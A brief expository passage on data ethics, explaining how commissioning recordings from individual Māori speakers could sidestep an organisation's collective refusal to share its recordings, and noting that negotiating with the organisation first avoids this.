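Commissioning text does not override any individual's refusal, but a community that had refused as a group might think its refusal had been overridden. If a Māori organisation declined to share its recordings and a company then paid individual speakers for new ones, every speaker would have consented, but the organisation's decision would have had no effect. The company could avoid this by negotiating with the organisation first, though the organisation might refuse again.
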